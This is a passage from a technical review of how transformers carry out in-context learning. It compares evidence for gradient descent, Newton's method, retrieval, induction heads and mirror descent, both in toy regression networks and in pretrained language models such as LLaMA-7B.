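| Exact least squares | 6 | 12 |

Other fitting methods are harder to tell apart, because several take the same first step and most converge to the same rule. The best tests therefore compare methods before they converge, or use tasks on which they converge to different answers.

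### Newton's method and the pace of improvement

Gradient descent uses only the slope of the error. A second-order method, such as Newton's, also uses the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes in each direction. For least squares, one version of Newton's method builds up an estimate $M$ of the inverse of the curvature matrix $H = XX^{\top}$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ is the column of targets:

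$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k H M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X y$$

With a learning rate of 1, one gradient step removes all the error in a direction with curvature 1. In a direction with curvature 0.01, each step multiplies the error by 0.99, so six steps still leave about 94% of it. A Newton iteration instead squares the fraction of the error that remains. If $M$, the estimate of the inverse curvature matrix, starts as the identity, that fraction starts at 0.99 in the low-curvature direction. Six iterations reduce it to $0.99^{64}$, or about 53%, and four more reduce it to about 0.003%.

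With this starting point, $k$ Newton iterations give exactly the same predictions as $2^k$ gradient steps, so a single prediction is not enough to identify the method that produced it. Their pace can distinguish the two methods, because each Newton iteration doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps, while each gradient descent step adds one.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, measured how quickly a transformer's predictions converge across its layers. They trained 12-layer transformers with softmax attention on noiseless regression problems with 20 input dimensions and up to 40 examples. They then froze the network and trained a new read-out for each layer to get a prediction from it. They also ran Newton's method and gradient descent on the same sequences and, for each layer, found the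 number of steps whose errors had the highest cosine similarity to the layer's errors. If a transformer and an algorithm converge at the same rate, the best-matching number of steps should rise linearly with depth.

Between layers 3 and 9, the matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer, and the last few layers were close to exact least squares. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, with some single layers making as much progress as hundreds of steps. Fu and colleagues found the same trends when they fitted a weight vector to the network's answers on many queries and compared those vectors instead.

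They also trained transformers on data in which half the directions had 100 times the variance of the other half. They chose the directions at random for each sequence, so no fixed preconditioner stored in the weights could correct for the uneven variance. The transformer performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, just as it had on ordinary data, whereas gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. This is better evidence than the layer-by-layer match because it uses the network's own output. The layer-by-layer match relied on retrained read-outs, which could do some of the computation themselves, and the rival algorithms were tested without them.

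These results are strong evidence against plain gradient descent at one step per layer. Conjugate gradients, which adapts its steps to the problem, also converged more slowly than the transformers, so better-chosen steps don't explain their speed either. But the results don't single out Newton's method. BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, showed the same straight-line trend, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformers approximate some second-order method. GD++ also remains a candidate, since with suitable parameters it converges about as fast as Newton's method.

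Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers, using three layers to set up the starting matrix and five to turn the result into a prediction. A 12-layer network built this way would complete only four iterations, but the trained one performed like 21 iterations, so it must be doing something other than this construction, even if it converges at a similar rate. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also gives results about what transformers can express. It shows that two layers of linear attention can perform one iteration of the matrix inversion, and that linear attention combined with ReLU layers, a simple kind of nonlinear layer, can approximate second-order methods for logistic regression.

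The same approach can separate methods that use all the examples together from those that process them one at a time. With the noisy pairs (1, 2) and (2, 5), least squares gives a multiplier of 2.4 and misses both targets slightly. An online version of gradient descent that fits each new pair exactly ends at 2.5, which fits the first pair less well than 2.4 does. Fu and colleagues found a similar bias towards recent examples in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence in order through a limited memory. The LSTMs had about the same overall error as five Newton iterations, but they were more accurate on recent examples than on early ones, while the Newton iterations were equally accurate on both.

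### Copying from similar examples

An induction head copies from the context and doesn't fit a model to it. For sequences of vectors, where it looks for similar observations instead of exact repeats, von Oswald and colleagues wrote its prediction in 2023 as

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\,\operatorname{softmax}(\beta\, s_{t'}\cdot s_t)$$

If $\beta$ is very large, the head copies the successor of the single best match, and if it is small, the head averages over many successors. The prediction is always a weighted average of successors in the context. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the prediction lies between 2 and 4 whatever the query, so this method can never output 6.

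Copying also works badly when the observations have many dimensions, because a close match becomes unlikely. Among 50 random directions in a plane, the one closest to a given direction is typically about 3.5 degrees away. In 60 dimensions it is roughly 70 degrees away, so the observation that followed it is a poor guide to what comes next. Least squares, by contrast, can combine information from examples that are very different from the query.

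Von Oswald and colleagues compared copying with regularised least squares on linear sequences. They kept the amount of context per dimension fixed and chose the best $\beta$ for each number of dimensions. The error of copying grew with the number of dimensions, while the error of regularised least squares barely changed and was always lower.

That comparison didn't include a transformer, so it only predicts how one would behave under each explanation. The evidence about real networks is still their error curves and the success of the linear copies of their softmax layers. Those copies worked less well when observations had few dimensions, so the networks may rely partly on similarity in that case, and an experiment with two or three dimensions would be a bad way to distinguish the explanations. Looking for a head that attends to the previous token wouldn't help either, since both explanations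 start with token binding.

For discrete symbols, such as words, a selective head and least squares can make identical predictions. Two symbols either match or don't, so the head averages over everything that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, which gives the frequency of each possible successor. Unregularised least squares gives exactly the same frequencies if each symbol is a vector with a single 1 in its own coordinate. An experimenter working with symbols would have to look inside the network to tell the two methods apart, and for a single layer of averaging it isn't obvious that they differ at all.

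### Retrieving a known task

A network that trains on a limited number of tasks has another option. It can store them all and use the examples only to work out which one it is facing. If the training set contains $M$ linear rules $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$, all equally common, and the targets have noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best possible prediction uses a weighted average of the stored rules:

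$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(-E_i/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_l \exp(-E_l/2\sigma^2)}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\right)^2$$

This is Bayesian inference, because the weight $p_i$ is the probability of rule $i$ given the examples. If the rule were instead a vector drawn from a standard normal distribution, the Bayesian prediction would be regularised least squares, also called ridge regression: $\hat w = (XX^{\top} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}Xy$.

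The two methods can give very different answers. On the original number pairs, the multipliers 1 and 4 have squared errors of 5 and 20. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, a network limited to those two multipliers gives almost all the weight to 1 and answers 3, while ridge regression gives a multiplier of 1.9 and answers 5.7.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used this gap to find when transformers stop relying on stored tasks. Their main network had eight layers, and each problem had eight input dimensions and up to 16 noisy examples. Before each training run they drew a fixed set of tasks, varying the size of the set between runs. They then tested the network on tasks from the set and on new ones.

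With up to about 64 training rules, the network behaved like the weighted average of stored rules, doing very well on those rules and badly on new ones. With more training rules, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and it did much better on new rules than the weighted average could. However, it was now less accurate on the training rules than an ideal memoriser.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network just hadn't trained long enough to learn so many rules. They gave it more sequences for each rule, which should favour memorising. The extra data pushed the network away from ridge regression for sets of 1,024 to 16,384 rules, but closer to it for sets of 32,768 or more, even though it added no new rules. Doubling the number of training steps did not move the threshold.

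Another test used new rules made by blending pairs of training rules. Halfway between two training rules, a network trained on 32 rules did as badly as the average of stored rules, while one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression. Another possibility is that the network stores every rule, but imprecisely. A model of this, which blurred each stored rule, did worse on new rules than the transformer, even with the best amount of blur.

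When the number of input dimensions went from eight to 32, the threshold rose only from about 16,000 rules to about 65,000. The number of stored rules needed to cover the space of possible rules would grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the results are very hard to explain by retrieval. But ridge regression only describes the answers, and gradient descent, Newton's method and a direct formula can all produce them, so the experiment doesn't show which method the high-diversity networks use.

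Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treated the network's output as a mixture of two predictors throughout training. One knows only the training tasks, and the other assumes the full distribution they came from. The weight on the memorising predictor depends on the log odds

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\left(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)$$

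$N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training tasks, and $K$ is the complexity of each predictor, estimated by compressing its code and data. A network should therefore use the simpler, generalising predictor early in training and switch to the memorising one once its accumulated advantage outweighs its extra complexity.

They fitted only three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to the outputs of trained networks. In regression, the mixture explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on average, and it did almost as well in a classification task and a task about drawing coloured balls from urns. The mixture also predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks, and the experiments largely confirmed this.

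Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when tasks are very diverse. In the urn experiments, networks kept drifting slowly towards memorising even then, which would mean that the threshold depends partly on training length. But when Raventós and colleagues trained small networks four times longer than usual, the threshold did not change. The two results concern different tasks, so both could be right.

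### Two circuits for the same job

An output halfway between memorising and generalising could come from one algorithm or from two running side by side. Researchers have to look at the model's components to tell which. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines the components of two-layer transformers that predict sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current one. The training set contained a fixed number of chains.

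They traced each circuit by replacing the vector on one route between components at a time with its average over many inputs, and measuring how much the prediction changed. Networks that generalised to new chains used an induction head that averaged over all matches. In networks that memorised, the first layer encoded each pair of neighbouring symbols, the second attention layer averaged these codes over the sequence, and the last MLP combined the average with the current symbol to look up a stored chain.

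A causal intervention supports this account of the memorising circuit. Gibson and colleagues took the averaged code from a sequence of one chain and inserted it while the network read a sequence from another. The network then predicted with the first chain's probabilities. The main regression studies lack this kind of swap, although here it mostly transfers the identity of a stored task.

The number of chains determined which circuit won, with two thresholds:

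- Below about 94 chains, the network went on to memorise without ever forming the induction head.
- Between 94 and about 7,000, it generalised first and memorised later.
- Above about 7,000, it seems to go on generalising however long it trains, though this figure is an extrapolation from how long memorising took in smaller sets.

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the circuits form relative to each other. Slowing only the induction head's learning roughly doubled this threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the last MLP the identity of the current chain raised it about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains the network can store and retrieve. A network between the two thresholds looks like a generaliser or a memoriser depending on when it is tested, which may explain part of the disagreement over task diversity.

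*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) describes a race between memorisation and in-context lookup in a one-layer network that learned arbitrary labels for random items. The queried item always appeared in the context with its label, so the network could either memorise the labels or look them up. The transition from memorising to looking up came at about 10,000 items. Close to that number, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up doing one or the other, and few did both. When the attention weights were heavily regularised, the ability to look up labels faded later in training.

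Looking up a label works for entirely new items without fitting anything to the examples, so success on new tasks is not in itself evidence of an internal optimiser. The type of circuit also does not always show whether a network is retrieving something. Gibson and colleagues found that a simplified version of the memorising circuit could also generalise almost perfectly if it was trained on enough chains and its averaged code could hold about 100 numbers, one for each transition probability. In the memorising transformers, by contrast, linear decoders suggested that the code held the probability of each known chain. A researcher therefore needs both to identify the circuit and to test the network on new tasks.

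One network can also use different methods at neighbouring positions. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained transformers on sequences that switch back and forth between several linear systems, with a label to show which system is about to resume. To predict the first observation after a switch, the network has to use the label. To predict the second, it can recognise the system from the first observation, and it largely ignored the label. For each ability, they removed as many connections as they could without losing it, and the two circuits that remained were completely distinct. The ability to use the label also appeared later in training than the other ability. An error curve averaged over positions would mix the two methods and might match a third algorithm that the network never runs.

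### Mirror descent for hidden weights

Sometimes the best description of a network is an optimiser other than gradient descent on a squared error. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences in which each symbol depends on one of the $m$ symbols before it. A random choice, with probabilities $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$, determines how far back to look, and a table of transition probabilities then gives the next symbol. The table is the same for every sequence, so the network can store it in its weights, but $\lambda$ changes from sequence to sequence and has to be estimated from the context.

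Ordinary gradient descent is awkward here because a step could make a probability negative. Mirror descent, in the version that suits probabilities, multiplies instead of adding:

$$\lambda_g \leftarrow \frac{\lambda_g \exp(\eta\, \partial \ell/\partial \lambda_g)}{\sum_h \lambda_h \exp(\eta\, \partial \ell/\partial \lambda_h)}$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well $\lambda$ explains the sequence. All the probabilities stay positive and still add up to one. D'Angelo and Flammarion showed that three attention layers can perform one such step from equal probabilities. The first layer calculates how likely each of the earlier positions was to have produced each symbol, the second averages these figures over the sequence, and the third applies a softmax to the averages. The softmax, which linear theories of in-context regression have to work around, is exactly what this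 update needs.

D'Angelo and Flammarion then trained three-layer transformers from scratch. At every sequence length tested, the trained networks' predictions were about as close to the truth as those of one-step mirror descent. Their attention patterns resembled the construction's, and a learned matrix in the first layer resembled the table of transition probabilities. The evidence therefore goes beyond matching performance, though no intervention confirmed that the networks use the construction's algorithm. For five-layer networks, the only evidence is performance, which was similar to that of two steps of mirror descent, though some training runs did better on long sequences. The researchers say explicitly that they don't claim these networks run two steps.

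The same single step also approximates Bayesian inference. Suppose there are two possible positions, and one observed symbol is three times as likely to follow from the first as from the second. With $\eta = 1/3$, one step moves $\lambda_1$ from 0.5 to 0.583. The exact Bayesian estimate, averaging over all possible values of $\lambda_1$, is also 0.583. D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that the two approximately agree whenever the evidence is weak and $\eta = 1/(m+1)$. After ten such symbols, however, the step gives 0.966 and the Bayesian estimate is 0.875. A smaller learning rate reduces this gap, and according to the theory, the rate should be inversely proportional to the sequence length.

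### Which differences matter

Whether a network runs gradient descent, Newton's method or mirror descent makes little difference to the claim that it optimises, because each method adjusts an implicit model to the context to reduce some measure of error. The difference matters more to someone looking for the parts of the optimiser. In the Newton construction by Fu and colleagues, for example, the iterations use only the inputs, and the targets come in at the end. A researcher who probed for targets that shrink from layer to layer would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the network had no optimiser.

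A direct formula for the least-squares answer is a more serious alternative explanation, because it has no intermediate model to improve. Retrieval matters most, since a network that only recognises tasks from its training needs no learning procedure for new ones. But the weights $p_i$ on the stored rules are exactly what one step of mirror descent gives, if it starts from equal weights, uses the learning rate $1/2\sigma^2$ and reduces the average of the errors $E_i$. If every descent step counts as optimisation, then retrieval does too. It seems better to ask how far the implicit model can move, and to test the network on tasks far from any it has stored.

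"Bayesian inference" and "gradient descent" are often compatible descriptions of the same network, since the first describes which answer it gives and the second how it gets there. Ridge regression, for example, gives the Bayesian answer when the rules are normally distributed, and a network can reach that answer by running gradient descent on the penalised squared error until it converges. Raventós and colleagues called their networks trained on many different rules non-Bayesian because those networks did not use the actual list of training rules as their prior. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the same answers are Bayesian if the prior is the distribution the list was drawn from, so the label depends on the choice of prior.

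The two descriptions imply different outputs when an optimiser stops early. In the number-pair example, one gradient step gives a multiplier of 1. So does ridge regression with a penalty of 5, which would be the Bayesian answer if the noise were very large. Doubling every number changes the gradient step's answer to 4 and the ridge answer to 1.6, so no single penalty can reproduce both of the gradient step's answers. If a network matches the Bayesian answer at every scale, its outputs can't show whether it used descent or a formula, and the evidence has to come from its activations.

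## Testing the claim in pretrained language models

Transformers trained on regression tasks are trained solely to do the kind of learning that researchers later look for in them. A pretrained language model trains on ordinary text, which seldom consists of inputs paired with targets, so the regression results suggest what to look for in a language model but don't show that it is there. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* raises this objection to the 2022 paper by von Oswald and colleagues, which has "Transformers" in its title but mostly studies one-layer networks on toy problems.

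Researchers also began testing language models directly in 2022. The early work tested a stronger claim than the regression work had made, and most of the evidence is against it. Later experiments looked inside the models for whatever carries the information learned from a prompt.

### Examples as fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on new examples, which changes its weights. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that putting the same examples in a prompt has a similar effect without changing the weights. They called in-context learning "implicit finetuning". On this account, gradient descent would in effect adjust the language model itself, rather than a small implicit model as in the regression work.

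Their argument starts from an identity. When gradient descent trains a linear layer with initial weights $W_0$, the total change is a sum of products, $\Delta W = \sum_i g_i x_i^{\top}$, where $x_i$ is a training input and $g_i$ is the error signal for that input, multiplied by the negative learning rate. For a new input $x$, the trained layer computes

$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,x = W_0x + \sum_i g_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

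The last sum is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and $x$ as the query. Dai and colleagues applied the identity in reverse, going from attention to a weight change. Without the softmax, attention to the examples in a prompt adds $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)$ to the output, as would a weight change of $\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$. They called the values $v_i$ "meta-gradients".

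In the original direction, $g_i$ comes from the derivative of a loss, but in the reverse direction, $v_i$ is just the value matrix's output for a token, and the algebra doesn't require it to be the derivative of anything useful. With the keys 1 and 2 from the number-pair example, the values 2 and 4 give a weight change of 10, which is a gradient step on the squared error up to scale. The values 7 and −3 give a weight change of 1, which has nothing to do with fitting the pairs.

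The case therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues used two language models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six text classification tasks. They either put up to 32 examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same order, with one step per example. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices. Four scores compared the results:

| Score | What it compares | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
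|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that the prompt also corrects | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Attention output | Cosine similarity of the changes that the prompt and fine-tuning make to each attention layer's output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Attention map | Cosine similarity of the attention scores under the prompt and after fine-tuning | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
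| Token ranking | Agreement on which example tokens get the most attention | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random rankings |

The prompt worked far better than fine-tuning did, which can by itself produce a high recall score. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the smaller model was 70.5% accurate without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the prompt. A method that accurate will also get most of fine-tuning's corrections right, and the prompt's recall on SST2 was 91.8%. On some other tasks recall was well above the prompt's overall accuracy, so there is probably some real overlap between the two methods.

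Dai and colleagues also altered attention by analogy with momentum. Adding a running average of past values lowered the perplexity of a small language model from 15.14 to 15.02 and raised its average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They took this as further support, but the average also makes the model favour recent tokens, which they note is known to help language modelling. The change might have helped just as much if attention had no connection with gradients.

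### The untrained-model control

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with untrained networks. A network with random weights can't have acquired an internal optimiser in training, so any similarity it shows must have another cause. The study used three versions of the 1.3-billion-parameter architecture: the trained model, one that kept only the trained embeddings and normalisation layers, and one with no training.

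They also corrected the attention-map score. The original compares whole attention maps, which resemble each other partly because the prompted and fine-tuned models start from the same weights. The corrected score first subtracts the map that the model produces without examples, so it compares only the changes. Deutch and colleagues report these scores:

| Score | Network | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
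|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | Trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| | Trained embeddings only | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| | Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Change in attention map | Trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | Trained embeddings only | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| | Untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

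The trained and untrained networks both average about 0.09 on attention outputs. On changes in the attention map, the trained network averages 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, but most of that gap comes from a single task, SST5. Without it, the averages are about 0.20 and 0.18. Deutch and colleagues write that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones, which is true for attention outputs but too strong for changes in the attention map.

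Untrained networks presumably score above zero because the prompt and fine-tuning feed the same example tokens through the same architecture. Whatever the cause, a positive score on attention outputs can't be evidence of anything training produced. The control doesn't rule out an optimiser in trained models, since a model could run one and still score 0.09 on this comparison.

The attention-output score had another fault. Dai and colleagues scaled each output to length one before calculating how much it had changed. Let $z$ be the output without examples, and let $r$ and $r'$ be two unrelated random updates, each with a squared length three times that of $z$. In many dimensions, $z$, $r$ and $r'$ are almost at right angles to each other, so the two updates should have a similarity of about 0. But $z+r$ and $z+r'$ are both twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the differences from the original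 output point along $r-z$ and $r'-z$, which both contain $-z$. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{(r-z)\cdot(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert} = \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot 2\lVert z\rVert} = \frac14$$

Two meaningless updates can therefore score higher than the original experiment's averages of 0.186 and 0.225. Comparison with the original random baseline did not reveal this because that baseline scored close to zero. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the trained model's average over all six tasks fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

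### What a layer can know

Fine-tuning also uses information that a forward pass doesn't yet have at the same layer. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, so the update to layer 5 depends on layers 6 and above. When examples are in the prompt, their effect on layer 5 can depend only on the layers below it. Deutch and colleagues call this constraint layer causality.

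A network could in principle get round layer causality by simulating a smaller network's forward and backward passes within its own layers. Deutch and colleagues cite a construction by Panigrahi and others that does this, but they know of no evidence that real models do. Layer causality doesn't rule out the weaker claim about a linear implicit model, because a single attention layer can compute that model's gradient.

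To test whether the constraint explained the low scores, they designed a fine-tuning method that satisfies it. They passed each layer's output directly to the model's final read-out to get a next-token prediction. Each layer then learned from the error of its own prediction, and no gradients passed between layers. This raised the average attention-output score over the six tasks from 0.102 to 0.167, and the average score for changes in the attention map from 0.267 to 0.336. Both scores fell on the news task, AGNews.

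This is mild evidence that in-context learning is closer to a layer-by-layer procedure than to ordinary fine-tuning. The scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out mundane explanations, such as the much larger gradients that their method produces. They also applied only ordinary fine-tuning to their untrained networks. The layer-by-layer version might improve an untrained network's scores just as much, so it would need to be tested on one before the improvement could be given much weight.

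### Sparsity, order and output distributions in LLaMA-7B

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) questioned both the fine-tuning claim and the idea of an implicit model. They mainly tested LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Their hypothesis was that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any pretrained transformer and any well-defined task, which they acknowledged may be too strong. One clear counterexample would refute it, but equivalence could still hold for some models and tasks.

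One of Shen and colleagues' objections is that real weights look nothing like the hand-built ones. The key and query matrices in the 2022 construction contain a few ones and are otherwise zero. At LLaMA's size, with 4,096 numbers each for the input and the target, more than 99.99% of the entries in those matrices would have to be zero, as would about 75% of the entries in the value matrix. They counted the entries close to zero in LLaMA and found far fewer.

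This is weak evidence, because the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, if a two-by-two matrix has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns all four entries into 0.5. A network that applies the same rotation throughout its residual stream computes the same function with no zeros in that matrix. An implicit model might also occupy only a small part of the stream. A better test would look for the construction's structure in any coordinate system, though that is much harder.

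They also object that the construction's projection matrix contains $\eta/N$, so it would have to change with the number of examples. This objection is fair for linear attention but applies less to softmax attention, which takes an average regardless of the number of examples.

Shen and colleagues' test of order sensitivity was more direct. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the gradients of all the examples before each step, so the order of the examples doesn't matter. They gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews examples in ten different orders and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token varied. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning the model on the same examples.

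Deutch and colleagues responded to a 2023 version of this argument. They said that gradient steps taken one example at a time also depend on the order of the examples, and that Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned this way. For example, if each step fits the newest pair exactly, training on the noisy pairs (1, 2) and then (2, 5) ends at a multiplier of 2.5, while the reverse order ends at 2.

Shen and colleagues also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a popular variant, with small batches. Both were still less sensitive to order than in-context learning. However, the team trained for up to 200 passes through the eight examples, measuring every 20 passes, and sensitivity fell as training went on. The fine-tuning claim concerns a single pass, where order should matter most, so the experiment doesn't settle that case.

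They extended the order argument to implicit models, where it works less well. Since tokens in a language model attend only backwards, the output of a stack of gradient-step layers also depends on the order of the examples. With the same noisy pairs, two such layers with $\eta/N = 0.1$ predict 5.7 for the query 3 when (1, 2) comes first and 5.64 when (2, 5) does. This difference may be too small to explain LLaMA's behaviour, but it shows that an implicit optimiser in a language model can be sensitive to order.

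For the last comparison, Shen and colleagues used four classification tasks, with one to eight examples. They took the ten most probable next tokens from the prompted model and from the fine-tuned one, counted how many appeared in both lists, and also calculated a version of the score that took the probabilities into account. On both measures, the prompted and fine-tuned models' predictions agreed less than the predictions from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. The gap was similar in models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

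Fine-tuning on so few examples also worked badly. With eight examples, accuracy on the four tasks was between 0.36 and 0.49, and reaching 0.65 to 0.75 took 512 examples. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompted model may need only a handful of examples because it is identifying a task it has already learned. Their results are strong evidence that prompting differs from long fine-tuning on a few examples, which tends to overfit.

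The results are much weaker evidence about an implicit model. To represent one, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer. In the 2022 construction, that matrix stays fixed and the learning happens in the activations. Training the value matrix to predict text is a different procedure, so it isn't surprising that it didn't match in-context learning. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all the possible sub-models.

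### Rewriting a context as a weight change

More recently, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a context has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a change in the block's weights. The proof needs no approximation of the softmax and puts almost no restrictions on the attention layer. This result might seem to support the fine-tuning claim after all.

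Suppose the attention layer outputs 3 for a query on its own and 4.5 for the same query after some context, and the next layer multiplies its input by 2. The context then raises that layer's output from 6 to 9. Without the context, a layer that multiplied by 3 would also output 9, so the context has had the same effect as raising the weight from 2 to 3. In general, let $A(x)$ be the attention output for the query alone, $A(C,x)$ the output with the context $C$, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the MLP. The smallest change to $W$ that replaces the context is

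$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\bigl(A(C,x)-A(x)\bigr)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ gives exactly the missing part, $W(A(C,x)-A(x))$. The update has rank one, so it affects inputs only through their component along $A(x)$. Blocks with residual connections also need a change to a bias vector. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

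If the context arrives one token at a time, the formula gives a sequence of weights, and Dherin and colleagues show that each change in the sequence is a gradient step on some loss. They also explain that this is less significant than it sounds, because any sequence of numbers has the same property. Suppose a weight goes from 2 to 2.4 and then to 3. The changes are gradient steps of size 1, the first on the loss $-0.4w$ and the second on $-0.6w$. Neither loss has a minimum, and nobody could have written them down before seeing the changes.

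An observation is evidence for a learned optimiser only if it would be less likely without one. The weight-change identity holds for every prompt and every setting of the weights, including the random weights before training, so it is not evidence that a model has learned to optimise. The same is true of Dai and colleagues' backwards identity. Dherin and colleagues also show, as the 2022 work did, that particular weights make the update a real gradient step on squared error, but this proves only that such weights exist.

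The identity may still be useful for measurement, since it turns a context into a weight change whose properties aren't known in advance. An implicit model should give one predictor for all queries, but the formula gives a different $\Delta W$ for each query. Dherin and colleagues therefore looked for a single weight change that would work for every query in a one-layer transformer trained on regression. As they increased the number of queries used to fit it, up to 100, it worked better on new ones. A researcher could run the same test on a language model, with an untrained model as the control.

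They also compared the implicit changes with real fine-tuning on the same regression examples. The two reduced the error at similar rates and changed the weights in similar directions. This comparison could have failed, so it is better evidence than the identity. But the network was trained on regression, where a resemblance to gradient descent was already known, and experience with the earlier similarity scores suggests running the same comparison on an untrained network.

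In attention-based networks, each extra example changed the implicit weights less than the one before, while in a recurrent network the changes remained unstable. Dherin and colleagues regard the shrinking changes as a sign of convergent learning. But the changes would shrink even if the network learned nothing useful from the examples, because softmax attention takes a weighted average, and adding a hundredth item to an average usually moves it very little.

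### Vectors that carry a task

Todd et al. and Hendel et al. found at about the same time that a language model condenses the task in a prompt into a compact internal vector, which Todd et al. called a function vector and Hendel et al. called a task vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations makes the model perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) describes how to find the attention heads responsible for in-context learning. The researcher averages each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. The researcher then makes spoiled prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that the task is no longer clear. A head's score is how much the probability of the correct answer rises when the head's output on the spoiled prompts is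 replaced with its average. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the top-scoring 2% of heads. In most of the models tested, adding this vector while the model processed spoiled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy.

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which had been the leading explanation of in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had proposed that induction heads play a major role in large models as well as small ones. Yin and Steinhardt gave every head in 12 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, a function-vector score and an induction score. The induction score measured how much attention a head paid to the correct earlier token when a random sequence repeated. The top 2% of heads on one score hardly overlapped with the top 2% on the other, and in seven models they didn't overlap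 at all. But the scores were correlated, and function-vector heads were typically at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

The correlation made earlier experiments misleading. Replacing the outputs of induction heads with their averages damages in-context learning, but some of those heads also carry function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters did little more harm than disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while leaving induction heads intact still caused a large drop in accuracy. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

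Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 2022 work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads matter more than function-vector heads for this improvement in all but the smallest models, though the difference shrinks as models get larger. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy after ten worked examples. Researchers call both abilities in-context learning, but an explanation of one may not explain the other.

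Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none of the final induction heads had started out as function-vector heads. They speculate that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

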